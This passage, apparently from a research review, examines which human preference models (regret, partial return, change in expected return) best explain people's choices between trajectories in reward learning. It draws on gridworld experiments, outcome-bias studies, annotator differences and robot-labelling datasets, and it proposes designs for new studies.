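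In one statistically significant result, asking which path people preferred to start with made their answers more probable under the regret model than the control group's answers were (p < 0.05 in the main text, p < 0.01 in an appendix). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had not intended this effect, and they conclude that the question shifted preferences toward the wrong model.

This shift may partly come from how the researchers ran the test. They compared the two groups pair by pair, using the probability that the regret model gave to each answer. If both groups chose the same van and the model used the same scale for both, the probabilities are equal and the pair drops out of the test. Judging from the published test statistics, about 140 and 120 pairs counted in the two tests that found no effect, but more than 300 counted in this one. The researchers chose the best scale for each group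 separately, so the scales probably differed here. Pairs on which both groups chose the same van would then also contribute small differences, which could add up to a significant result if one group answered a little more consistently.

The reward-learning results were also mixed. When the algorithm assumed that preferences depend on the change in expected return, answers to the "start with" question led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's answers did. When it assumed that preferences depend on regret, answers to the question about decision-making helped only with larger amounts of data. The researchers judged these results from plots and did not test them for significance.

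Researchers could still get a more direct answer from the published choices. They could count how often people chose the better decision over the luckier result in the pairs with a tunnel trip. They could also calculate how well the change in expected return predicts the answers of people asked about decision-making, to check whether those people judged by results anyway.

### Judging the same decision by its result

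Psychologists call this tendency outcome bias. People rate the same decision higher when it turns out well, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated this in five experiments with students. In one, 20 people were asked to evaluate the thinking behind medical decisions and rate each decision from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 ("clearly correct"). One case was a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. The physician's decision to operate got an average rating of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died.

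Each person rated both versions of every case, well apart in the sequence. Across the 140 pairs of ratings, the successful version got the higher rating in 44% and the unsuccessful one in 9%, and the ratings were equal in 46%. Someone who judged only the decision, as the regret model does, would rate both versions equally every time, while someone who judged by the result would always favour the success. These students were in between, although many said they had remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them.

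Another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, which are closer to the lottery example. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice got an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The winning version got the higher rating in 60% of all such pairs. Ratings also depended on how a declined gamble would have turned out. Taking the certain $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Neither regret nor the change in expected return accounts for this effect, because under both, a segment's score depends only on what happened in it and what the agent could expect.

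The 1988 samples were small, and rating both versions may have made people try to be consistent. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Participants could continue only after correctly answering questions about the risk, the decision-maker and the result. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. These are large effects by the usual conventions in psychology, but they come from a single scenario.

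*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2,058 American adults, included a stronger version of the case. The successful operation carried an 8% risk of death and the failed one only 2%, so the failed operation was the better decision. People still rated it lower, at 0.88 compared with 1.66, and the effect recurred when they answered the question again about four weeks later.

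People don't necessarily regard this as a mistake. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but most participants in the replication thought they should. The 44 replication participants who said that outcomes definitely or probably should not count still rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations, though the size of this effect is uncertain with so few people.

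### From rating decisions to comparing paths

If people treat trajectories like these medical decisions, they should prefer lucky segments even when the decisions were equally good. The clearest test would show people two vans that enter the same tunnel from the same cell but come out at different exits. If both vans drove optimally afterwards, the regret model predicts an even split, while the change in expected return predicts that people will choose the luckier van. Outcome bias suggests that asking people to judge the decision-making would not completely remove their preference for lucky segments.

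But preferring the luckier van isn't an error if the question is "Which path do you prefer?" A person can reasonably prefer winning a lottery to losing it and still think that buying the ticket was foolish. The medical studies asked participants about the quality of a decision, so they show that outcomes influence people's answers even when the question is about the decision. They don't show whether people who are asked for a preference judge the outcome or the decision.

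Baron and Hershey told people the probability of each result and how the story ended. In the tunnel task, people had to compare all the possible exits to work out whether entering was wise. The segment could also stop before the van arrived, so they had to judge how good the segment's final position was. Judging by either model is therefore harder here than in the written cases. The stakes were also much lower, so a bad exit may influence judgments less than a patient's death does.

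Trajectory comparisons also show people two cases side by side, and the evidence on how this affects outcome bias is mixed. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, found that most people blamed a lucky and an unlucky person equally when they judged both. When different people judged each case, outcomes affected blame, apparently because they changed how probable people thought the harm had been. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, expected side-by-side judgments to reduce the bias, but found that people gave outcomes more weight. Their participants compared someone who had fair intentions and a bad result with someone who had selfish intentions and a good result.

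The difference may come from what was paired. When two people do the same thing, seeing both makes it obvious that only luck separates them. When their intentions also differ, the results may be easier to compare than the intentions. By analogy, people might ignore luck when both vans enter the same tunnel but prefer the luckier van when an unlucky good decision is paired with a lucky bad one. The choice between regret and the change in expected return matters most for the second kind of pair, because the two models predict opposite choices.

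### Risk as another explanation

Regret and the change in expected return both weight possible results by their actual probabilities. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, consider people who give rare events too much weight and dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Under the paper's typical settings, such a person treats a 0.5% chance as if it were about 6%, so buying the lottery ticket looks like a good decision to them even before the draw.

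One study used simulated users who compared a robot's possible actions near pedestrians. They saw 50 simulated results for each action, rather than a single one that might be lucky or unlucky. When the users were sensitive to risk, an algorithm that allowed for this learned better rewards than one that assumed users judged actions by their average result. The simpler algorithm did better when that assumption was true. No people took part, so the study doesn't show which assumption fits human choices among trajectories.

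A person who prefers a winning lottery ticket to no ticket may be judging the result, or may think the ticket was worth buying. Asking them to compare a clip of a losing ticket with one of no ticket could help separate the two. Someone who judges by results would choose no ticket, while someone who judges the decision but overweights small chances would still choose the purchase.

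## Differences between participants

Nearly every result so far treats the participants as one person. Knox and colleagues fitted one scale per preference model to all 1,812 choices, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted one per model to all of a group's answers. In their ethics statement, Knox and colleagues call it "convenient-but-flawed" to assume that many people's preferences can simply be combined. They were thinking of people who want different things, but people who want the same thing may also compare drives differently or with different amounts of care.

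Regret's pooled loss of 0.573 in 2022 could mean that the 50 participants each followed regret loosely, or that some followed it closely and others hardly at all. As an example of the second case, suppose half the participants choose the better drive 95% of the time and the other half guess. Together they choose the better drive 72.5% of the time, and a model that predicts this share for everyone has a loss of 0.59. With a separate scale for each half, the average loss would be 0.45.

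### Two readings of the start-value weight

The same ambiguity affects the fitted weights, which are −0.53 for the start value and 0.94 for the end value, compared with −1 and 1 in the regret model. Everyone may give the start value about half the weight it has in that model, or about half the people may choose by regret while most of the others ignore the start value.

People who choose by partial return alone would give the end value a weight of 0. If everyone else gave it a weight of 1, the average of 0.94 would mean that about 6% of people, or three out of 50, could be choosing this way. The start-value weight would then imply that 53% choose by regret and 41% by partial return plus end value.

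This conclusion, which Knox and colleagues don't draw themselves, depends on treating their weights as simple averages over people. That is only approximately right under the logistic rule, because people who choose more decisively have more influence on the fitted weights. If those who choose by partial return were only a third as decisive as everyone else, the same end-value weight would be consistent with about 16% of participants, or eight people, choosing that way.

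It is hard to tell from the pooled choices which preference model fits, as two drives that differ only in where they began illustrate. One van starts 12 moves from the destination and drives toward it, stopping 9 moves away. The other starts 6 moves away and drives in the wrong direction, also stopping 9 moves away. Both lose $3 on plain road. The table gives the predicted share of choices for the first van, using the fitted scale.

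| Who is choosing | Share for the direct drive |
|---|---|
| Someone who chooses by regret | 88% |
| Someone who ignores the start | 50% |
| A group in which everyone half-counts the start | 75% |
| A group in which 53% choose by regret and the rest ignore the start | 70% |

The two groups differ by only 5 points, and the gap would disappear if 64% of the second group chose by regret. But the individuals in the second group differ a lot from one another.

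Researchers can sometimes separate such groups without knowing who gave which answer. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) includes a toy case with two annotators, who could also represent two subpopulations. A model with the right description of how the annotators answer recovered both sets of preferences from the combined data. In the driving experiments, though, the researchers are still trying to find that description.

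### What the experiments report about individuals

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether people who followed the regret rule well in practice also followed it well later. For each of the ten people they had taught regret in the delivery task, they calculated the share of answers that matched the rule in the last six practice pairs and in the 50 pairs of the main task. Spearman's rank correlation between the two shares was −0.137 (p = 0.706). This gives no sign that some people are consistently better at following regret, but it is very weak evidence that they aren't. With ten people, the correlation needed to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and six practice pairs measure a person's skill only roughly.

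Among people who learned a rule in the delivery task and then applied it in the space task, those taught regret reported finding it harder to focus than those taught partial return. They rated the difficulty at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2, on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"). They were also less confident that they could work out the quantity they had learned, rating their ability at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0. Both differences were statistically significant, with ten people in each group. Among people who stayed in the delivery task, neither rating differed significantly between the two groups.

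Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the lessons didn't bring people's choices closer to regret in the space task because learning about regret and then learning a second game tired them out. The ratings are consistent with this, although 2.4 is still close to the easy end of the scale. Checking whether the people who found it hardest to focus also followed regret least would be a more direct test, but the paper reports only group averages. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, since the control groups seemed to follow regret without any lessons.

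The published averages and variances occasionally reveal individual answers. The ten people taught regret in the delivery task rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 out of 7 on average, with a variance of 1.61. Only one set of ten whole-number ratings fits both figures: seven 7s, a 6, a 5 and a 3. So most of the group always agreed with the rule, but one person leaned toward disagreeing.

### Goals, beliefs and consistency

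Two people may choose differently because they want different things, because they expect different things to happen next, or because one answers less consistently. Teaching everyone the same scoring rules and excluding people who misunderstood them should reduce all three differences, so ordinary annotators probably vary more than the participants in these experiments.

A single choice rarely shows which kind of difference is involved. Suppose a van stops behind a row of houses, 4 cells from the destination in a straight line but 8 moves away by road. Its position is worth 43, but someone who overlooks the houses will think it is worth 47. That person will prefer this drive to an otherwise similar one that stops 6 moves from the destination, in a position worth 45. Someone who likes that part of the map, or who clicked on the wrong drive, might make the same choice.

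Mistaken beliefs can mislead an algorithm that assumes regret, as the wrap-around grid showed. Marklund and Van Roy analyze the case of unlimited data, where the person's choices reveal the advantage they see in each action, meaning how much worse they think it is than the best one. The algorithm then looks for rewards that would produce the same advantages in the real environment. An agent trained on these rewards takes the actions with the highest advantage, which are the ones the person believes are best. It therefore behaves as if the person's mistaken beliefs were true, so the robot in the grid would keep driving into the left wall.

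The bootstrapped return includes the person's own estimate of future reward, so an algorithm that uses this model can learn that the person overrates the position behind the houses without inferring that driving there earns a reward. It can distinguish the two because the estimate affects a segment's score only at its last state, while a reward counts whenever the van passes through. If people favour a cell only when a drive stops there, they probably expect reward to follow.

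This works only if people choose by bootstrapped return or partial return. The table summarises Marklund and Van Roy's analysis of whether an algorithm with unlimited data would learn rewards that match the person's goals. For people who choose by regret, the analysis assumes that the algorithm knows how the environment works.

| How the person chooses | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
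|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

If someone chooses by regret with mistaken beliefs, the bootstrapped model can fit their choices perfectly if its rewards are the advantages they see and it includes no future reward. This leads to the same mistake as the regret model. Whether people consider the starting point therefore affects how well an algorithm can correct for their beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy mention extending their model with a separate value for the starting state, but they don't test this.

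Pooling participants' choices creates a further difficulty, because each person has their own estimate of the future. Marklund and Van Roy fitted their two simulated people separately, using thousands of comparisons for each. Even on their five-by-five grid, the algorithm must estimate the values of 25 states for each person. It could not do this reliably from 40 or 50 choices, but a single set of estimates for everyone might not match anyone's beliefs. A compromise would be to fit one set of rewards for everyone and describe each person's beliefs with one or two numbers, such as how much they allow for houses in the way.

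### Unreliable people and people with another rule

Research on learning from crowds has mostly dealt with differences in how consistently people answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses the same reward function for all annotators but gives each one a number that multiplies the difference in learned reward between two trajectories before it enters the logistic function. The number is large and positive for someone who answers reliably, near zero for someone who guesses, and negative for someone who tends to choose the worse trajectory.

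Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people who differed in how decisively they chose, how much they discounted the earlier steps of a segment, and how often they made accidental errors. Most of the simulated people had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that Brown and colleagues (2019) observed in human feedback. Their method estimates each person's reliability from the pattern of agreement in the crowd and gives reliable people more influence. Agents trained this way usually behaved better than agents trained on a majority vote, especially when error rates varied widely. The method can also identify a minority whose preferences consistently differ from those of the majority.

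These methods could misjudge people whose preference model differs from the one the method assumes. All of Chhan and colleagues' simulated people compared sums of rewards. In the earlier example of a van that detours to a coin, partial return favours the detour, but someone who follows regret chooses the direct drive. If many pairs were like this, a method that assumes partial return could give someone who follows regret a negative reliability score and therefore reverse their answers, even though they understood the game and answered consistently. An error rate measured against summed rewards has the same weakness.

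Adding a constant chance of random answers didn't improve the fit to the 2022 choices, but Knox and colleagues used the same chance for everyone. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a few people guessed much more than the others.

### Studies of individual annotators

No published study appears to have fitted the regret and partial return models separately to each person's choices between trajectories. Other studies offer some evidence that annotators differ, but they can't show why.

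*Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) breaks down by person the judgments of five people who compared movements of simulated robot hands. Most of their average scores agreed with the overall preference. Each person judged a different random sample of pairs, so some of the disagreement may come from the samples. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that crowd-sourced trajectory labels may mix several distinct preferences, which methods designed for one annotator may fail to capture. This is a proposed explanation for some of its results, not a measurement of individual annotators.

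Asking the same person twice gives better evidence. De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, had 31 people each judge the same 25 pairs of robot paths three times, in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a first-person video. The researchers report significant differences in preference consistency between the interfaces. But nobody judged a pair twice in the same interface, so someone who changed their answer may have seen something new in the other view, or may just have been unsure.

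*FARPLS* (2024) tested a labelling system for videos of a robot arm moving objects. Each participant judged 105 different pairs and saw 10 of them again in the same interface, spread through the session, without knowing how many were repeats. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) also uses repeated answers to separate real differences between people from noise, though its participants chose among possible robot actions in a scene instead of comparing trajectories. In both studies, if two people disagree with each other and each gives the same answers again later, carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

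### What a test for each person would need

It may not be possible to study differences between participants with the 2022 data, because Knox and colleagues deleted the workers' identification numbers after matching choices to survey answers. A new analysis would need another record of which choices came from the same person.

Even with such a record, about 36 usable answers per person would not be enough to classify people reliably. Regret's advantage in total loss averages 1.7 per person. If everyone chose by regret in exactly the same way, a normal approximation suggests that about 18% of them, or nine out of 50, would by chance give answers that fit partial return better. Reducing that share to 5% would take about 115 answers per person on the same mixture of pairs.

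Better pairs would help more than longer sessions. A session of 45 comparisons could include 20 pairs that differ only in where the drives began, like the one in the table above. If everyone gives the start half weight, most people would choose the direct drive about 15 times. If some people choose by regret and others ignore the start, the first group would choose it about 18 times and the second about 10. Chance would often move one person's count by two or three, but 50 people should be enough to show whether the counts form one cluster or two. "Same" answers would also help, since someone who ignores the start has no reason to prefer either drive.

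Another 15 pairs could have the same starting point and partial return but different end values. People who choose by partial return alone would split these about evenly, while people who look ahead would usually choose the van that ended closer to the destination. The last 10 comparisons could repeat earlier ones to measure consistency. Everyone should judge the same pairs. People within each of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' groups did not all judge the same pairs, so one person's answers could fit the regret model better than another's simply because the first person had easier pairs.

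Ten repeats would still give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency, with a standard error of around 15 percentage points. A hierarchical model could make better use of the data. It estimates each person's weights and scales together with how they vary across the group, and it moves uncertain individual estimates toward the group average. The model would have to allow for two clusters, because otherwise it could pull the estimates for distinct groups toward a middle value that describes few people.

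The researchers would also need to measure what people believe about the value of each position. After some comparisons, they could ask participants to drive the van from where a segment stopped to the destination. A person who takes a long way round, or tries to drive through a house, has probably misjudged the value of that position. They could then calculate both regret and the sum of partial return and end value from the route each person expected, and check whether the results predict that person's choices better than calculations from the true values do.

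## Evidence from robots, simulated bodies and games

The choices used to test the preference models so far all came from people who had learned the scoring rules of a small grid game. People who label behaviour for a learning system usually watch a few seconds of video and are not told how many points anything is worth. Several features of the grid games could have favoured one model over another, and most video tasks lack at least some of those features.

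### What the gridworlds made easy

The drives lasted three moves, so most of a move's consequences came after the segment had ended. A longer clip contains more of them, which should help partial return, as it did in Knox and colleagues' simulations. But this depends on how much of the task a clip covers, and video clips, like the drives, often cover little of it. Robot simulators take many steps per second, so a clip of 200 steps may last only four seconds.

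Participants also saw the whole map, including the destination, which helped them judge how good the van's last position was. A camera that follows a robot through a maze may show neither the goal nor the next wall. People then have to guess what comes next, and their guesses will differ from the true state values that the regret model uses. Compared with the regret model, partial return should then fit people's choices better, and so should Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, which uses the person's own estimate of the future.

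When people don't have a goal like the game's, which is to earn as much money as possible, they may pay more attention to what happens within the clip, and partial return would then fit their choices better. They may also judge something that none of the formulas includes, such as whether a robot's walk looks natural.

The gridworld rewards were small whole numbers, but nobody can watch a simulated cheetah run and add up its speed minus the energy it uses at each of 200 steps. This should make partial return a worse fit for people's choices, but exact regret would require people to calculate the same sum and also forecast future reward. Moving from gridworlds to simulated bodies would mostly favor a rougher form of regret, in which people notice mistakes without working out how much each one lowers the return.

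Most people can find a decent route across a ten-by-ten grid and can see that a walking robot has stumbled, but few could say whether a robot hand is turning a pen as efficiently as possible. If people can't recognise the best behaviour, regret should predict their choices less well, and partial return would do better if the rewards are easy to see.

These changes pull in different directions, so the gridworld results alone don't tell us which model would fit choices between videos.

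### Labels that came with rules

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses the researchers' own labels for simulated robots that walk, hop, cross mazes and handle objects. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics to label tasks that also included driving and five Atari games. For *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) collected a smaller set of labels by asking ten people outside the research team to compare clips of a robot arm pressing a button or opening a door.

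| Labels | Labellers | Comparisons | Clip length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The researchers | 100 to 1,000 per dataset | 100 steps (3 seconds) |
| Yuan and colleagues | About 100 paid workers | 2,000 per task | 40 to 200 steps (2 to 4 seconds) |
| Taranovic and colleagues | 10 people | 50 per person and task | 64 steps |

Kim and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues did not teach their labellers a reward function, but they did give them written rules for choosing. The rules of Yuan and colleagues show how much this matters, because they correspond to different preference models in different tasks:

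| Task | Written rule | Closest preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, Enduro and Qbert | The clip with the higher score is better | Partial return |
| Ant robot in a maze, if both ants walk normally | The ant closer to the target is better | Partial return plus end value |
| Robot hand with a hammer | A nail already driven in beats one that is still going in | Partial return plus end value |
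| Two-legged walker | A robot about to fall is worse than one walking normally, even if it went further | Any model that counts the end value |

The hammer rule contradicts the regret model, which predicts an even split between a hand that is driving in a nail perfectly and a hand with nothing left to do, because neither makes mistakes. For the ant robot, Kim and colleagues prioritized reaching the goal quickly and broke near-ties by how far the ant had moved, which is closer to giving credit for progress.

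If partial return fit the Breakout labels best, this would mainly show that the workers had followed their instructions. Yuan and colleagues also checked the workers' answers against experts' answers and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial with cars turning left, the task description, five worked examples and this filter together raised agreement with the experts to 98%. These steps are useful for training a car, but they remove the variation that a study of how people choose would need to measure.

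Kim and colleagues come closest to testing partial return directly. They compared their own answers with those of a program that always picks the clip with the higher sum of benchmark rewards, and found frequent disagreement in all tasks. In one pair, the program picked an ant that was closer to the goal but had flipped over, while the human labeller picked the other ant.

This doesn't show that people look beyond the clip, because the benchmark's designers wrote its rewards, and the labellers' own rewards may differ. A person who counts flipping over as a large penalty would disagree with the program even if they only added up rewards. The rewards the program used in the maze are also unclear, because Kim and colleagues describe the maze's standard reward as zero until the ant gets close to the goal. Under that reward, two ants far from the goal would tie.

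### Regret on the same labels

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, applied the regret model to some of Kim and colleagues' labels. Their method assumes that the agent should keep some randomness in its behaviour, in which case the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy takes it:

A(s, a) = α × log π(a | s)

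Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and α sets how random the policy can be. Since negative regret is the sum of the advantages, a segment's score is the sum of these logarithms. The algorithm adjusts the policy until the segments people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected.

The table compares the resulting policies with those from two methods that learn rewards. One adds up a learned score for each step, like partial return, and the other is Kim and colleagues' model, which gives the steps different weights. A result of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. Each "expert" dataset had 100 human comparisons, and each "replay" dataset had 500.

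| Robot and dataset | Summed scores | Weighted steps | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Regret beat summed scores on three datasets and did much worse on the fourth. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the fourth dataset's labels may not follow regret, because they learned from Kim and colleagues that one person had produced those labels using rules planned in advance. But the written rules for the hopper are nearly the same as those for the walker, and regret did well on the hopper. The rules also require marking down a robot that is about to fall, which should favour a model that looks ahead.

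### Why a better policy is weak evidence

A policy's score depends on much more than the preference model. In this comparison, the regret method learned a policy directly, while the other two learned a reward function and then used a separate algorithm to find a policy. The regret method also only approximated regret, using the assumption about randomness.

Because 100 to 500 comparisons were too few for their regret method, Hejna and colleagues first trained another network to predict people's answers from whole clips. They used it to label many more pairs, then trained the regret method on those labels. They built the labeling network without assuming either regret or partial return.

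Implementation can affect scores more than the choice of preference model does. Kim and colleagues also trained a model that sums a learned reward over the steps, and its policy scored 11.6 on the hopper's replay dataset. Hejna and colleagues' version scored 60.2 with the same human labels and the same type of algorithm for finding the policy. The 49-point difference is about twice the largest gap between the regret and summed-reward models' scores in the table.

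Changing the algorithm that finds the policy can reverse which reward model scores higher. Yuan and colleagues trained two reward models on the same crowd labels, one that sums the steps equally and one with learned weights. For the running and hopping robots, equal weights scored 73.3 on average and learned weights 69.1 with an algorithm called implicit Q-learning. With another algorithm, TD3BC, equal weights scored 51.9 and learned weights 71.8. The human answers were the same in both cases, so at least one of these rankings is not evidence of how people chose.

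Taranovic and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration, although a program generated the labels in this part of their work. They trained a network to score segments, then let the policy learn from the scores in two ways, with the same preference model in both cases. Across ten tasks, the robot arm succeeded in an average of 78% of attempts when the policy used the score of a whole segment, and 67% when it used the scores of single steps.

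Their experiment with human labellers shows the same problem. On the door task, their own method, which they justify by regret, succeeded 86% of the time. Contrastive preference learning, the regret method of Hejna and colleagues, succeeded 56% of the time. Imitating the recorded behaviour without using the preferences succeeded 74% of the time, so one regret method did better than imitation and the other did worse.

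If a model that sums rewards learns better from the labels of a program that also sums rewards than from human labels, that would be some evidence that people choose differently. In Kim and colleagues' walking and hopping tasks, such a model's average score fell from 79.6 with the program's labels to 62.4 with human labels. But three quarters of that drop came from a single hopper dataset, and noisier human answers could also have caused it. Yuan and colleagues used implicit Q-learning on similar tasks and found almost no difference, with scores of 73.7 for a program's labels and 73.3 for crowdsourced labels.

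### How a learned reward can imitate regret

A more basic problem would remain even with a perfect algorithm for finding policies. If nobody has fixed the rewards, an algorithm that assumes partial return can learn the advantages of actions as if they were rewards. In the delivery task, it would assign a reward of 0 to a move straight toward the destination and −2 to a move away from it on plain road. For each pair, it would then predict the same probability as the regret model does with the true rewards.

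This can happen whenever the network is flexible enough to give any score to any action in any state. For example, the formula of Taranovic and colleagues adds up the network's output for each step and passes the difference between two clips' totals through the logistic function. They call the output an advantage and most earlier work calls it a reward, but the formula is the same and fits people's answers equally well under either name.

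Hejna and colleagues' regret method is more restricted, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to one. A flexible partial return model can learn any scores that this method could learn, so it can fit the training choices at least as well, even if people choose exactly by regret. The regret model could do better only at predicting new choices.

The gridworld researchers avoided this problem by fixing the rewards when they compared the models' predictions. Another way to avoid it is to change the environment. If a road closes, a move toward the closure may become a bad decision, while the reward for driving along a metre of road stays the same. If an algorithm has learned advantages and treated them as rewards, its predictions should therefore get worse after the closure. If people choose by summed rewards, the learned rewards should still predict their choices.

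### Studies that assume a model

Recent papers mostly base their choice of preference model on earlier work. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) cites criticism of summed rewards and uses regret instead. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) sums rewards and uses programs as labellers, with 16% or 28% of their answers altered to imitate human mistakes. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses human labels collected by earlier projects, but compares reward models by how well the resulting policies perform.

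Robotics studies with live participants often address something other than which preference model fits people's choices. *CRED*, for example, compares three ways of choosing which questions to ask participants. In its navigation task, the researchers told the 25 participants to prefer routes that avoid asphalt roads and mentioned that grass might use more energy. They then translated these instructions into exact weights, such as −5 for asphalt and −2 for grass. The median correlation between these weights and the inferred rewards was 0.78 with the new way of choosing questions, and 0.57 and 0.38 with the other two.

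All three versions assumed that people compare total rewards, so the results can't show whether they do. The navigation task would also have been a poor test of this, because regret and summed reward rank complete routes between the same two points the same way.

Comparisons of single replies from language models barely distinguish between the preference models either. Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, a common way of training language models on such comparisons, is the one-step case of their regret method. Comparisons of conversations with several turns could distinguish between the preference models, but as of April 2026 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew of no widespread use of such comparisons in training.

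### When people know they are training an AI

People may also answer differently depending on how their answers will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024 and 2025) in which some people went against their own judgment to teach a learning system norms they wanted it to have.

This could well apply to paid labelling, since labellers often know or can guess that their answers will train something. It might also affect which preference model fits. Labellers who see themselves as teachers have a reason to reject a bad decision that happened to turn out well, because choosing it could encourage the robot to repeat it. Their answers would then fit a model based on regret better, and one based on the change in expected return worse.

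However, the effect may be small in the datasets described above. Deciding which of two robots walks more steadily involves few norms that a labeller might want to promote, and written rules and accuracy checks leave paid workers less freedom to teach what they like. The effect would probably be larger where labellers get only a general question and the behaviour raises a moral issue, such as how closely a car may pass a cyclist.

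### A test outside gridworlds

A driving simulator would suit a more decisive study. People are familiar with traffic, researchers can control every situation, and a planning program can estimate how well a trip could still go from any point. Participants would watch videos and answer "Which do you prefer?" The researchers would give them no rules for choosing and would not exclude people who disagree with experts. They could check attention with questions about what happened in the video.

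The researchers would first need to find out what participants care about without favouring either partial return or regret. They could estimate rewards from choices between pairs of complete trips with the same start and destination, because both models make the same predictions for such pairs when nothing depends on chance.

These rewards would have to be limited to a short list of visible events, such as each second of driving, a collision, hard braking or arrival. A network that could reward any position on the map might learn to reward progress, which would make the models indistinguishable again. People's choices between complete trips would also show whether the list was good enough. If it predicted those choices badly, it would evidently be missing something people care about.

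With the rewards fixed, participants would compare short clips. As in the gridworld test for individual participants, some pairs would differ only in how good the starting position was, and others only in how good the final position was. In a third set of pairs, the car that collected more reward would have made less progress. The researchers would fit each model's scale on some participants and measure its loss on others, to check that the result doesn't depend on a few people.

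The sample would not have to be very large. Suppose 100 people each judge 20 pairs that differ only in where the car started, and on average they choose the car with the worse starting position 60% of the time. Even if individual rates varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, this average would be more than five standard errors above 50%.

To learn which features of the gridworlds affected the result, the researchers could randomly assign people to different versions of the study. Some would see a map with the destination, and others only the view from behind the car. Some would learn a points system first. Clips could last 3 or 20 seconds, and the researchers could tell half the participants that their answers would train a self-driving car. If regret predicted choices better only when people saw the map, for example, the gridworld result would not apply to most robot videos.

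Finally, the researchers could close a road, tell participants about the closure and collect new comparisons on the changed map. Each model would then predict these choices using the rewards estimated before the closure. Regret and partial return plus end value would use new state values, while partial return would give the same events the same scores. For example, a clip of a car approaching the closed road would keep its partial return, even though the car would now be making much less progress toward its goal.
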